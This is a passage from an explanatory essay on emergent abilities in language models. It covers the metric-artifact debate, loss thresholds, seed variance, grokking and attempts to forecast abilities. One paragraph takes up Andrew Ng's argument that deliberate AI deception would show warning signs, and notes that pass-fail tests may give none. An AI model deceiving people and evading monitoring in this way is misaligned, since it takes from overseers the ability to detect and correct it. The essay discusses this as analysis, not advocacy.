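Wei's other objection was that smooth improvement on some tasks doesn't establish smooth improvement on all of them. On a BIG-bench task about converting text to or from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the cross-entropy loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. Wei also cited the 2022 results, in which scores on some tasks jumped even when partial credit was given.

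Schaeffer and colleagues have a good answer to part of this, because some partial-credit scores are harsh too. BLEU, the translation metric, compares sequences of up to four words. It scores the three-word sentence "hello there general" zero even when the reference translation is identical, because neither contains a four-word sequence. For longer sentences, if errors are independent, BLEU is roughly p^2.5, because it takes the geometric mean of the scores for sequences of one, two, three and four words. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.8 then lifts the score from 0.05 to 0.57. This is gentler than exact match on a five-token answer but still far from linear.

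ROUGE-L-Sum, a metric for summaries, can also fall sharply when the chance of an error on each token rises slightly, for example from 0.05 to 0.1. So a jump in BLEU or ROUGE isn't strong evidence against the metric argument. This weakens one of Steinhardt's examples, the rise in GPT-3's translation scores, and the results that Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 using metrics that give partial credit.

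The kink in the loss is harder to explain by the choice of metric, because the derivation assumes that the loss is smooth. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, raised the same general objection in Quanta Magazine, saying that the literature still shows jumps on one-step tasks or with continuous metrics. Later training experiments examined such cases more closely, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token itself.

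Wei also pointed to tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it suddenly improves. A scoring rule that rewards a higher p can exaggerate steady progress but can't turn it into a decline, so something in the models' answers to those tasks must have got worse and then better. Chain-of-thought prompting is similar, because writing out the steps hurts small models and helps large ones. This reversal is the interesting part, and it would remain under a different metric even if the curve became less steep.

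Wei also responded to other explanations for the jumps. To check whether the logarithmic axis caused them, Wei plotted GPT-3's arithmetic scores on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Wei accepted that a series of models very closely spaced in size might show a continuous rise, but argued that the rise still couldn't be predicted from the flat stretch before it.

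### What nobody had predicted

Sanmi Koyejo told Quanta Magazine that "the transition is much more predictable than people give it credit for." A researcher might predict it by measuring p in small models, extending the trend to a larger one and using the formula to calculate the accuracy. If p seemed likely to reach 0.8, the predicted accuracy on a five-token answer would be 33%, even if every small model had scored close to zero.

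The argument also predicts when longer answers should become possible. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves the same result for an answer with k independent parts and adds that the scale at which success becomes visible grows by a factor of k^(1/α), where α is a positive number that measures how quickly errors fall with scale. If the loss falls as the inverse square root of the number of parameters (α = 0.5), a five-token answer needs 25 times as many parameters as a one-token answer to reach the same accuracy. Someone who knew the curve for short answers could then predict the model size at which long ones would appear, provided that p was the same for both.

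Schaeffer and colleagues predicted what would happen when they rescored existing models, and the curves they wanted to smooth out had been public for a year or more, so they didn't make a forecast of this kind. Wei's earlier comparison of loss with accuracy hadn't produced one either. He said he knew of no substantial evidence that smooth scores could predict exact-match or multiple-choice results, though he called it an open question and said a score that could predict them would be very significant. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a related objection in Quanta Magazine, saying the abilities are "still unpredictable" in the sense that Schaeffer's paper doesn't explain which metrics will show an abrupt improvement or when.

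One commenter on LessWrong noted that people had chosen accuracy before they knew anything about emergence, while Schaeffer and colleagues chose edit distance afterwards, to explain jumps already observed. Once the results are known, someone can always find a way to redraw a steadily rising curve as a straight line, but that doesn't help predict a curve nobody has seen yet.

Another commenter replied that partial credit is a natural idea and that edit distance and the Brier score aren't much stranger than accuracy. The commenter also predicted that most benchmarks would continue to show smooth progress under those two measures. Checking this prediction would be a fair test of whether the metrics were chosen because they produce smooth curves, but a smooth curve would still have to be connected to something people care about. As a third participant put it, nobody knows what level of perplexity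 corresponds to the ability to rewrite a large body of code without help.

The argument therefore weakens the claim that jumps are sudden more than the claim that they are unpredictable. On multi-digit arithmetic and the LaMDA tasks, it gives good reason to think that the scoring produced at least part of the jump, and that a flat line of exact-match scores is poor evidence that small models are learning nothing. Success on whole answers is still just as sudden for people who need whole answers. The argument also shows that a flat accuracy curve doesn't prove a jump was unforeseeable. Forecasting tests, which researchers ran later, are needed to show whether anyone can foresee one.

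### A disclaimer and its headlines

Schaeffer and colleagues said in both versions of their paper that nothing in it means that language models can't have emergent abilities, but their other claims became weaker between the spring and the December conference. In the first abstract, preserved in Barnett's post, they suggested that existing claims of emergence were "creations of the researcher's analyses". In the May preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the conference version, they called it "possibly responsible for some" and added that their explanation and Caballero's could both be true. The weaker wording fits their evidence better, since they had retested arithmetic on one family of models and a selection of tasks on another.

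The headline of Stanford HAI's May 8 article had no such caveat, and the article opened with the claim that language models are not greater than the sum of their parts. Less than a year earlier, the same institute had published Wei and Bommasani's explanation of why emergent abilities were worth studying. The article quotes Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", which is a much stronger claim than the disclaimer. It also incorrectly gives the number of metrics as 29 instead of 39.

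Its boldest claim is that we don't need to worry about stumbling on artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. Schaeffer adds that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The experiments don't support this, because they covered arithmetic, a set of benchmark tasks and small image models, and didn't forecast any ability. The Decoder's *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged* handled the paper better. It reported the disclaimer and pointed out that Schaeffer and colleagues hadn't examined in-context learning, which might be a real case of emergence.

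In December 2023, the machine learning conference NeurIPS named the paper one of its two outstanding main-track papers, out of 3,540 accepted papers. Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, gave no reasons for the choice. They reprinted the preprint's abstract, in which alleged emergent abilities "evaporate", instead of the revised one. The award shows that a committee of experts thought highly of the work, but without their reasons we can't know whether they believed that all the jumps were mirages or just admired a clear argument about measurement.

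Quanta Magazine's article in early 2024 covered the critics at length under a neutral headline about how quickly language models learn unexpected skills. WIRED republished it that March as *Large Language Models’ Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, and l33tdawg (2024) shared it under that title on a security news site. Anyone who read only the new headline would have missed Li's and Tamkin's objections.

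The argument has held up better as advice to researchers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends checking the metric first in any claim of emergence, then the choice of test questions, the prompt and the mechanism inside the model. Miranda similarly advised researchers to find a metric close to what they care about, know its drawbacks, and not be surprised by a jump if they give credit only for a perfect answer.

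Others have used the paper to reassure people about future AI. In a 2024 letter, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared exact match to a combination lock with ten digits. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises gradually, its chance of opening the lock will seem to jump. Ng then argued that if AI ever learns to deceive people deliberately, developers who keep testing and monitoring their systems will see signs long beforehand and have time to prevent it. But a developer who can only see whether the lock opens gets no such warning. Ng's argument therefore depends on a way to measure partial progress toward deception, which neither Ng nor Schaeffer and colleagues supplied.

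## Experiments that looked for jumps under smooth measures

If jumps in ability come only from harsh scoring, they should disappear whenever researchers switch to a smooth score. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 and LaMDA, which other people had trained, with one run for each size. Researchers who train their own models can also test a model at many points in its training, repeat a run to see whether the result was luck, and look inside the network before and after a jump. Several of these experiments found abrupt changes that remained under a smooth score, though in some of them something else in the model was changing gradually.

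### Performance plotted against loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University plotted performance against loss instead of model size, because a small model trained on a lot of text can beat a larger one trained on less. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens and gave it 12 tests. They also trained 28 models with up to 6 billion parameters on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens.

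On each test, scores from models of different sizes fell on roughly the same curve when plotted against loss, but mostly not when plotted against compute. On eight tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, none of the three large runs beat chance until its loss had fallen to about 2.2, after which scores began to climb. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), GSM8K (math word problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The 28 shorter runs stayed close to chance on all four.

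The four tests that share the threshold of 2.2 are two kinds of test, each in two languages, so their agreement is less striking than it looks. The threshold also applies only to models trained on the same text with the same token vocabulary. Du and colleagues found a similar link between loss and scores in two families of open models, LLaMA and Pythia. They couldn't look for the threshold in those models because even the largest Pythia model does no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints weren't available. The evidence for the threshold therefore comes from one team's models.

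They proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If L is the loss, η is the threshold and chance performance counts as zero, then

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss falls. For models trained on the same amount of text, the loss falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, so the threshold in loss corresponds to a threshold in size:

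N = N₀ ÷ (η − L∞)^(1/α)

Here L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. A smooth scaling law is therefore compatible with an ability that first appears at a particular size, which is how Wei and colleagues define emergence.

### A threshold or a chance baseline

To test the metric argument, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. The probability stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then rose. The Brier score began to improve earlier, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but that improvement doesn't mean much.

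A model can improve its Brier score without getting better at choosing answers. Du and colleagues therefore used a chance baseline of 0.75, the best score a model can get on these four-option tests if it ignores the question. The early gains never made the score better than this baseline.

They then applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had removed the jumps. On all four tasks, they argue, only the largest model beat the chance baseline, so the smooth curves still contain an abrupt start. This depends on their guess that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each Brier score by the number of options. A model can also have learned something and still have a Brier score worse than the baseline. For example, a model that is always certain and is right 40% of the time would score 1.2 on four-option questions, even though it is more accurate than guessing.

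On MMLU, though, accuracy was at chance too. The test has 14,042 questions, so luck will rarely move a guesser's score by more than about 0.7 percentage points, and a gain of several points would have been visible. The multiple-choice format can't fully explain the flat stretch, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, rose from the beginning. Du and colleagues think that MMLU is simply harder.

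Improvement on the four tests starts late, but performance "gradually climbs" once the loss falls below the threshold, and the new definition doesn't require a jump. The definition also covers far more than these tests. An untrained network is at chance on trivia and reading comprehension too, so those abilities must also have started improving at some point, probably before the first checkpoint. The two groups of tests may differ only in how early improvement begins.

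The models couldn't tell right options from wrong ones on MMLU and C-Eval until fairly late in training, by any of the three measures, so the threshold on these benchmarks is more than an artifact of scoring. Performance then began to improve, which is evidence against assuming that flat performance will stay flat, but not evidence of a sudden change inside the model. The case for a real threshold is weaker on the math problems, because Du and colleagues scored them only by exact match, which could have hidden earlier progress.

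### Equal loss, unequal ability

Some later work on small models supports the idea of a loss threshold. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) tracked how models of several sizes learned to recall and continue sequences from earlier in their input. Larger models learned this from fewer examples, but at every model size one of the abilities appeared at a loss of about 0.065 and another at just over 0.1. The exception was the smallest model, which on one measure changed at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest.

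Models with similar perplexity can perform differently on downstream tests when their training text differs. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) continued training existing models in a new language, with or without some English in the mixture. The two versions had similar perplexity, but the one with English suddenly improved by 8 points on downstream tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar gain. Without English, performance fell almost to zero in the first few steps, probably because the model lost its ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

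Du and colleagues kept their training text fixed, so this result narrows their finding but doesn't contradict it. Two models with the same loss on the same kind of text will probably have similar abilities. But a developer who changes the data, as developers usually do between generations of models, can't assume the old threshold still holds.

### Hundreds of runs of the same model

The charts that started the debate show one training run for each model size. But training involves chance, because a number called the random seed determines the parameters' starting values and the order of the training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues at Harvard University trained the same small models hundreds of times, changing only the seed.

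One task was adding 40-digit numbers after training on numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds for each model size. The models wrote the answer backwards and had hints marking each digit's position, which makes the task easier for a transformer. The other task was counting from one number to another. The models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to produce sequences of 60, with 250 seeds.

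At many sizes of the addition models, some runs handled the longer problems well, others failed, and few landed in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose mostly gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high.

A made-up example shows how this could produce a jump on an ordinary chart. Suppose a failed run scores 2% and a successful one scores 90%, and that the chance of success rises steadily over five model sizes:

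| Model size | Chance of success | Average of many runs | One possible set of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.8% | 2% |
| 2 | 30% | 28.4% | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 46.0% | 2% |
| 4 | 70% | 63.6% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81.2% | 90% |

A researcher who had only the last column would report that the ability emerged at size 4. Another researcher with different seeds might report size 2 or 3. With these odds, 57% of such series would contain one clean jump, and about 41% would fall back at least once after rising. If luck explained most of the famous jumps, we should therefore see quite a few curves that rise and then fall. Zhao and colleagues point to BIG-bench tasks with curves that oscillate this way. GPT-3's addition scores didn't fall back, but only two of the eight models scored well above the floor, so there was little opportunity to see a fall.

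When Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, a smooth counterpart of exact match, the addition runs still split into two clusters. This measure has no all-or-nothing cutoff, so a cutoff can't have created the clusters. The worst token is arguably a strict choice. The researchers chose it because mistakes are rare and an average over a long answer would hide them, so an average would probably also look smoother.

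Their results don't fully support the idea of a critical size either. Runs that learned addition first appeared abruptly, once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. (An attention head is a part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to draw information from.) Smaller models seemed unable to learn addition with any seed. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher with one run per size would have put the threshold too high. The models are also so small that adding a single head doubles the number per layer, so an abrupt change at that point is hardly surprising.

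The counting task offers an explanation for curves that dip before they rise, which Wei had cited against the metric argument. As the models got wider, average accuracy across all runs fell and then recovered, but average accuracy among runs that got at least half the answers right rose throughout. The overall average fell at first because a smaller share of runs reached that level.

### From toy models to pre-trained ones

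Training a large language model 200 times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues imitated separate training runs. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on one of several mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, one group of runs scored near zero and another scored 25% or more. With over 20%, all 80 runs scored around chance or better, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version did so reliably with only 10%. The two groups also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers, whereas the distribution of loss on general training text had a single smooth peak.

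Random guessing would score 25%, and the runs near zero weren't producing valid multiple-choice answers. Much of the split is therefore between models that had relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions and models that hadn't, so it is weak evidence about whether models acquire knowledge of law or history suddenly. Because all 80 runs shared most of their parameters, the experiment also can't measure how much 80 complete training runs would differ.

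The average score can also jump, as it did in a third experiment. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule that moves the first auxiliary verb. The other training sentences favored one rule or the other. Once 10% of them favored the correct rule, the average score jumped from near zero to about 80%. Gradually changing odds explain some sudden rises, but each case has to be checked separately.

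Results from full training runs are mixed. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty runs of Pythia models and found that downstream performance was largely stable across seeds and followed predictable scaling laws. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models trained with different seeds first became more alike, then diverged, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster and the smaller ones never did, so the seed may matter less at the sizes people actually use. But both results rest mainly on averages, which can look stable even when a few abilities depend on the seed.

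*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found such abilities in the Pythia family. Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues at New York University used ten training runs with different random seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, the model had to supply the next digit in a repeating string. All ten runs learned this at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some runs of the smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at very different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

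In the plotted run, the probability of the correct digit stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. These were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of training. Because the answer is a single token, the jump can't be explained by small errors adding up over a long answer. But probability can rise steeply while its logarithm changes more gently, so the curve alone isn't decisive.

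Better evidence came from inside the network. Baherwani and colleagues at NYU took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the model from just before it. The earlier model recovered most of the missing performance, which showed that the change in these patterns was enough to produce most of the jump. Their tests were elementary, so it remains unclear whether larger models gain more sophisticated abilities in the same way. Berti and colleagues point out that no one has tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list like this.

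*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a fair test of smooth scoring. It compared the log-probabilities that a model assigned to the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in each pair at successive points in training. This comparison gives a model no credit for assigning a higher probability to both sentences. For most grammatical patterns, the gap between the two widened over the same stretch of training in which accuracy rose. The overall training loss fell smoothly and did not show when the model learned each pattern.

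Timing is sometimes consistent across training runs. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, and they probably help with repetition tasks like the one above. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) repeated six training set-ups with three seeds each and found that the heads appeared at nearly the same point across seeds. Models also gain skills in a fairly consistent order, though how consistent depends on when a skill counts as gained. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order across pairs of models and found an average correlation of 0.86 when the threshold was 50% performance, but 0.53 when it was half of the model's own best performance.

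### When the loss is flat too

The metric argument gives people a reason to trust the loss as a measure of progress, since it usually falls smoothly while accuracy stays flat. But *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) had already described a task on which the loss doesn't reveal progress. Barak later compared emergent abilities to clearing a hurdle.

The task is called sparse parity. The network sees a string of, say, 50 numbers, each of them 1 or −1. The right answer is the product of three of them, always in the same positions, and the network has to discover which three out of 19,600 possibilities. Finding only one or two of the positions is no better than guessing, because the product of the remaining numbers is equally likely to be 1 or −1.

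Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on problems like this. In almost all of them, both the error rate and the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply. It looked as if the network had found the solution by random search.

The researchers ruled out random search. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some runs should finish almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. The time a run took also depended heavily on its starting parameters. The researchers measured how far the parameters had moved from their starting values and found steady progress throughout the flat stretch. In the cases they could analyze mathematically, each adjustment changes the parameters for the three relevant positions slightly differently from the rest, and these small differences add up over thousands of adjustments. They also proved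 that one simplified type of network has an error rate of at least 49% for nearly all of its training time.

This weakens the evidence each side relies on most. A flat score, or even a flat loss, doesn't show that a model is learning nothing, so models that scored at chance on MMLU might still have been making progress that none of Du's three measures could detect. But nobody would use the smooth measure here to grade answers, and the ability to answer correctly does arrive suddenly.

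Sparse parity is an extreme case, chosen because partial knowledge of the solution does not help predict the answer. In most language tasks a partly right idea does help, and Barak and colleagues leave open how many of those tasks contain a problem like sparse parity. Even on parity, two of their network designs showed no flat stretch. The experiment also follows a single network through training, whereas the original dispute was about separate models of different sizes.

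### Inside a network that groks

One of Steinhardt's examples of a sudden change was grokking, in which a network masters new problems long after it has memorized its training examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues, including Steinhardt, worked out what was happening during the delay.

In one experiment, a one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but nearly all the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to almost 100%.

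They examined the trained network and found that it treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds by rotating. It does this at five frequencies and picks the answer on which all five agree. The network performed noticeably worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies, and slightly better when they removed everything else.

Knowing the method, Nanda and colleagues could go back and look for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well each version did using only those five frequencies, and how well it did on its training examples without them. This divided training into three periods:

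- **Up to about 1,400 passes:** the network memorized its training examples and made no use of the five frequencies.
- **From 1,400 to 9,400:** the rotation method gradually formed, while performance on new pairs hardly changed.
- **From 9,400 to 14,000:** the network shed its memorized answers, and performance on new pairs shot up.

Weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters, drove the last two periods. Rotation works with smaller parameters than memorizing thousands of sums does, so weight decay favors rotation. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks never grokked.

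Grokking also depends on having too little data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that networks need more training to generalize from smaller datasets, and in Nanda's experiments the delay vanished once the network had enough examples. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules in *Omnigrok*, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they did this by controlling the size of the initial parameters.

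Large language models usually train under very different conditions from those in grokking experiments. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, 93% of the documents appeared only once, which leaves a model much less opportunity to memorize first and generalize later. Du and colleagues suggest that a model might still memorize the few sums in its training text long before it learns to add, but they didn't test this. Grokking is good evidence that an abrupt result can have a gradual cause, but it doesn't establish that GPT-3 learned addition that way.

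The measures also came too late to serve as a warning, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to look for. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues' analysis took a great deal of manual effort for one small network and one task, and even with the measures, they could not calculate in advance when the change would come.

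## Attempts to forecast an ability before it appears

Wei replied to the metric argument by proposing a practical test. Researchers would take the accuracy and loss of some small models, predict the loss of a large one, and convert that prediction into an exact-match score. If this worked, abilities might still appear suddenly, but researchers could predict them.

Forecasts registered before a large model has finished training are the best evidence that abilities can be predicted, but they are rare. Most researchers instead set aside the largest models' scores, fit a curve to the rest, and check how well it predicts the scores they set aside. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to all the scores, but someone who tries several formulas can still report only the one that worked.

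### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known registered forecasts appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the month before Schaeffer and colleagues posted their paper. To forecast GPT-4's loss, OpenAI trained small models by the same method, with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted

loss = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that remains however much compute goes in. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. The curve came very close to GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own computer code, which wasn't in the training data.

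The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = α ÷ C^k

where α and k are positive constants. It registered its predictions before training ended, using only information available before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups, according to how well smaller models did on them. OpenAI plotted the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

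This forecast partly passes Wei's test, because a program that doesn't work gets no partial credit. But the formula requires a pass rate above zero, so OpenAI used only problems that every small model could solve at least once in many attempts. Some of those models might have scored zero on an ordinary test, but they already had some ability to solve the problems. OpenAI also didn't publish how large the forecast's error was and kept GPT-4's size and compute secret, so outsiders can't repeat the forecast.

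Wei accepted that some of GPT-4's results could be predicted from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but said that other behaviors couldn't be predicted even from models trained with half.

### Hindsight neglect

OpenAI gave a task called hindsight neglect as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports the contest's results. In hindsight neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50, takes the bet, and wins. The bet was still bad because it loses $85 on average.

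*Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the solved examples in the prompt are correct but misleading. In all of them, good bets won and bad bets lost, so a model could pick up the rule that a bet was right if it won. That rule gives the wrong answer to every test question, because the test uses only bets where the outcome and the odds disagree. Larger models are generally better at picking up patterns from a prompt, which may be why they did worse.

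Accuracy fell over several of OpenAI's smaller models and then rose sharply with GPT-4. This pattern is harder to explain with the metric argument than a flat line followed by a rise. All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look flat, but it can't turn progress on a question into a decline. If the models' chance of a right answer fell, partial credit would show the fall too, and a forecaster who measured that chance more precisely would only have become more confident that GPT-4 would fail.

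When a score is averaged over many questions, accuracy can fall even as the average probability of the correct answer rises. Suppose that on three two-option questions, a model gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10, and a larger model gives them 0.49, 0.49 and 0.90. Accuracy falls from two out of three to one out of three, although the average probability rises from 0.37 to 0.63. This could produce a dip, but a decline over several models followed by a sharp rise would be a strange coincidence. More likely, the models really did start answering differently.

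It is less clear whether scale caused the change, because OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained GPT-4. Wei and others had already reported such reversals in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). Anyone who knew that work might have guessed that performance on hindsight neglect would eventually recover, but could not have predicted which model would show the recovery.

### Sampling until a small model succeeds

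Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tried to measure the rare successes that an ordinary test rounds down to zero. Their method, PassUntil, works as follows:

1. Have a small model answer a question, choosing each token at random according to its probabilities.
2. Check the answer and try again until one or two answers are right, giving up after about 100,000 attempts.
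3. Divide the number of right answers by the number of attempts. One success in 20,000 attempts gives a success rate of 0.005%.
4. Repeat this for models of several sizes, fit a curve to the success rates, and extend it to a larger model.

The curve comes from the same reasoning as the metric argument. If the loss on every token of the answer falls toward zero as the same power of the number of parameters N, then multiplying the token probabilities together gives

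success rate = exp(−c ÷ N^α)

Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the success rates of a model with 2.4 billion. They gave each model up to 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so compute grew with the square of the size, and the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much as the next. They tried two mixtures of training data, one of code and one of code and general text. They also compared a single curve for the whole test with separate curves for each question:

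| Test | Actual success rate | Error with one curve | Error with a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, trained on code | 5.99% | 9.3% too high | 0.05% too low |
| HumanEval, trained on code and text | 4.28% | 21.3% too high | 2.9% too high |
| Date questions from BIG-bench | 0.35% | 9.0% too high | 1.7% too high |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.26% | 8.7% too low | 19.3% too high |

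The errors are relative to the actual rate. In their abstract, Hu and colleagues mention only the smallest of the eight, 0.05%. They describe that prediction as made before training started, though they published it together with the result. A typical error was closer to 9%, which is still good for success rates this low.

Some questions were so hard that the small models almost never got them right, which left too few successes to fit a separate curve. For these, Hu and colleagues predicted the large model's loss on the correct answer and converted it to a success rate, using the relationship between the two that they had found on easier questions. This is very close to the procedure Wei had asked about, and it worked at a small scale. But the 2.4-billion-parameter model still failed on about 94% of its HumanEval attempts and more than 99% of its attempts at the other two tests. Hu and colleagues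 had forecast slight increases in success rates rather than a jump.

Hu and colleagues then tested eight BIG-bench tasks that require a model to follow an odd pattern in its prompt. On five, success rose faster than the formula predicts, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. They call this "accelerated emergence" and fitted curves to it only afterwards. They used just 20 questions per task, but the curves for all five bent in the same direction.

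The bend is hard to reconcile with one common explanation of jumps, that a task has many steps and the model has to get them all right. Hu and colleagues proved that if success on each step follows the formula, success on the whole chain can't accelerate in this way. The easy steps improve early, then the hardest step limits success on the whole chain. They suggest that a model may instead contain several circuits, or internal methods, for the same task, with a better one taking over as models grow. A formula with two circuits fits the curves more closely, but it also has more adjustable numbers, and they admit that their check was superficial.

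PassUntil also can't handle multiple choice, because even a model that knows nothing will soon guess correctly.

### Comparing a hundred public models

Training a series of models just to make a forecast is expensive. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this by using about 100 models that others had already released. They reduced the models' scores on standard benchmarks to a few underlying skills. They assumed that compute improves the same skills in every family of models, but that some families gain more skill from the same amount of compute. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve relating these skills to weaker models' scores on a harder task, and used it to predict the scores of stronger models.

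On several supposedly emergent tasks, scores followed a smooth S-curve that was predictable from small models. Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 and similar models would perform as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and used the same approach to estimate how much chain-of-thought prompting would help more capable models.

Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's agent scores from its scores on simpler benchmarks. They call the prediction precise in their abstract but give no error there, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how large a gap in compute it covered. The problem was also easier than Wei's. Predicting from simpler benchmarks is useful if you have a model and want to know what else it can do, but a developer who hasn't trained the model yet would have to forecast the simpler scores first.

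### Fine-tuning to bring the jump forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the case OpenAI had left out, in which every available model performs at chance. They found that with fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, performance starts to rise above chance in weaker models than it otherwise would. Using more examples made the rise start in even weaker models.

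They used loss on general text to measure how advanced a model was, as Du and colleagues had done. They then fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples, D, and found the loss E at which performance started to rise for each D. The relationship followed

E = k(log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are fitted constants. Finally, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt, which gave a forecast for models without any fine-tuning.

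They fitted this to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model from the open OpenLLaMA series and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four tests, the forecast loss was within 0.1 of the true loss, the standard they had set for success. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how far ahead the method could forecast. The earliest successful forecasts spanned a 4.3-fold gap in compute on MMLU, 3.9-fold on the math problems of GSM8K, 2.3-fold on a grammar test and 1.9-fold on common-sense questions.

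This is a real advance on extending a flat line, which gives no forecast. But it forecasts at most a few doublings of compute ahead, which Snell and colleagues themselves contrast with OpenAI's factor of 1,000. They also compared several versions of the formula on the same four tests, so the reported errors may make their preferred version look more accurate than it is.

Snell and colleagues made one forecast of an improvement that had not yet been observed. On APPS, a difficult programming test, even the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that a larger LLaMA 2 would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta released no LLaMA 2 model larger than 70 billion parameters, so the forecast can't be checked. The predicted starting point was only 0.15 lower in loss than the 70-billion-parameter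 model, and for large models an error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to more than a doubling of the number of parameters.

### The trouble with wrong options

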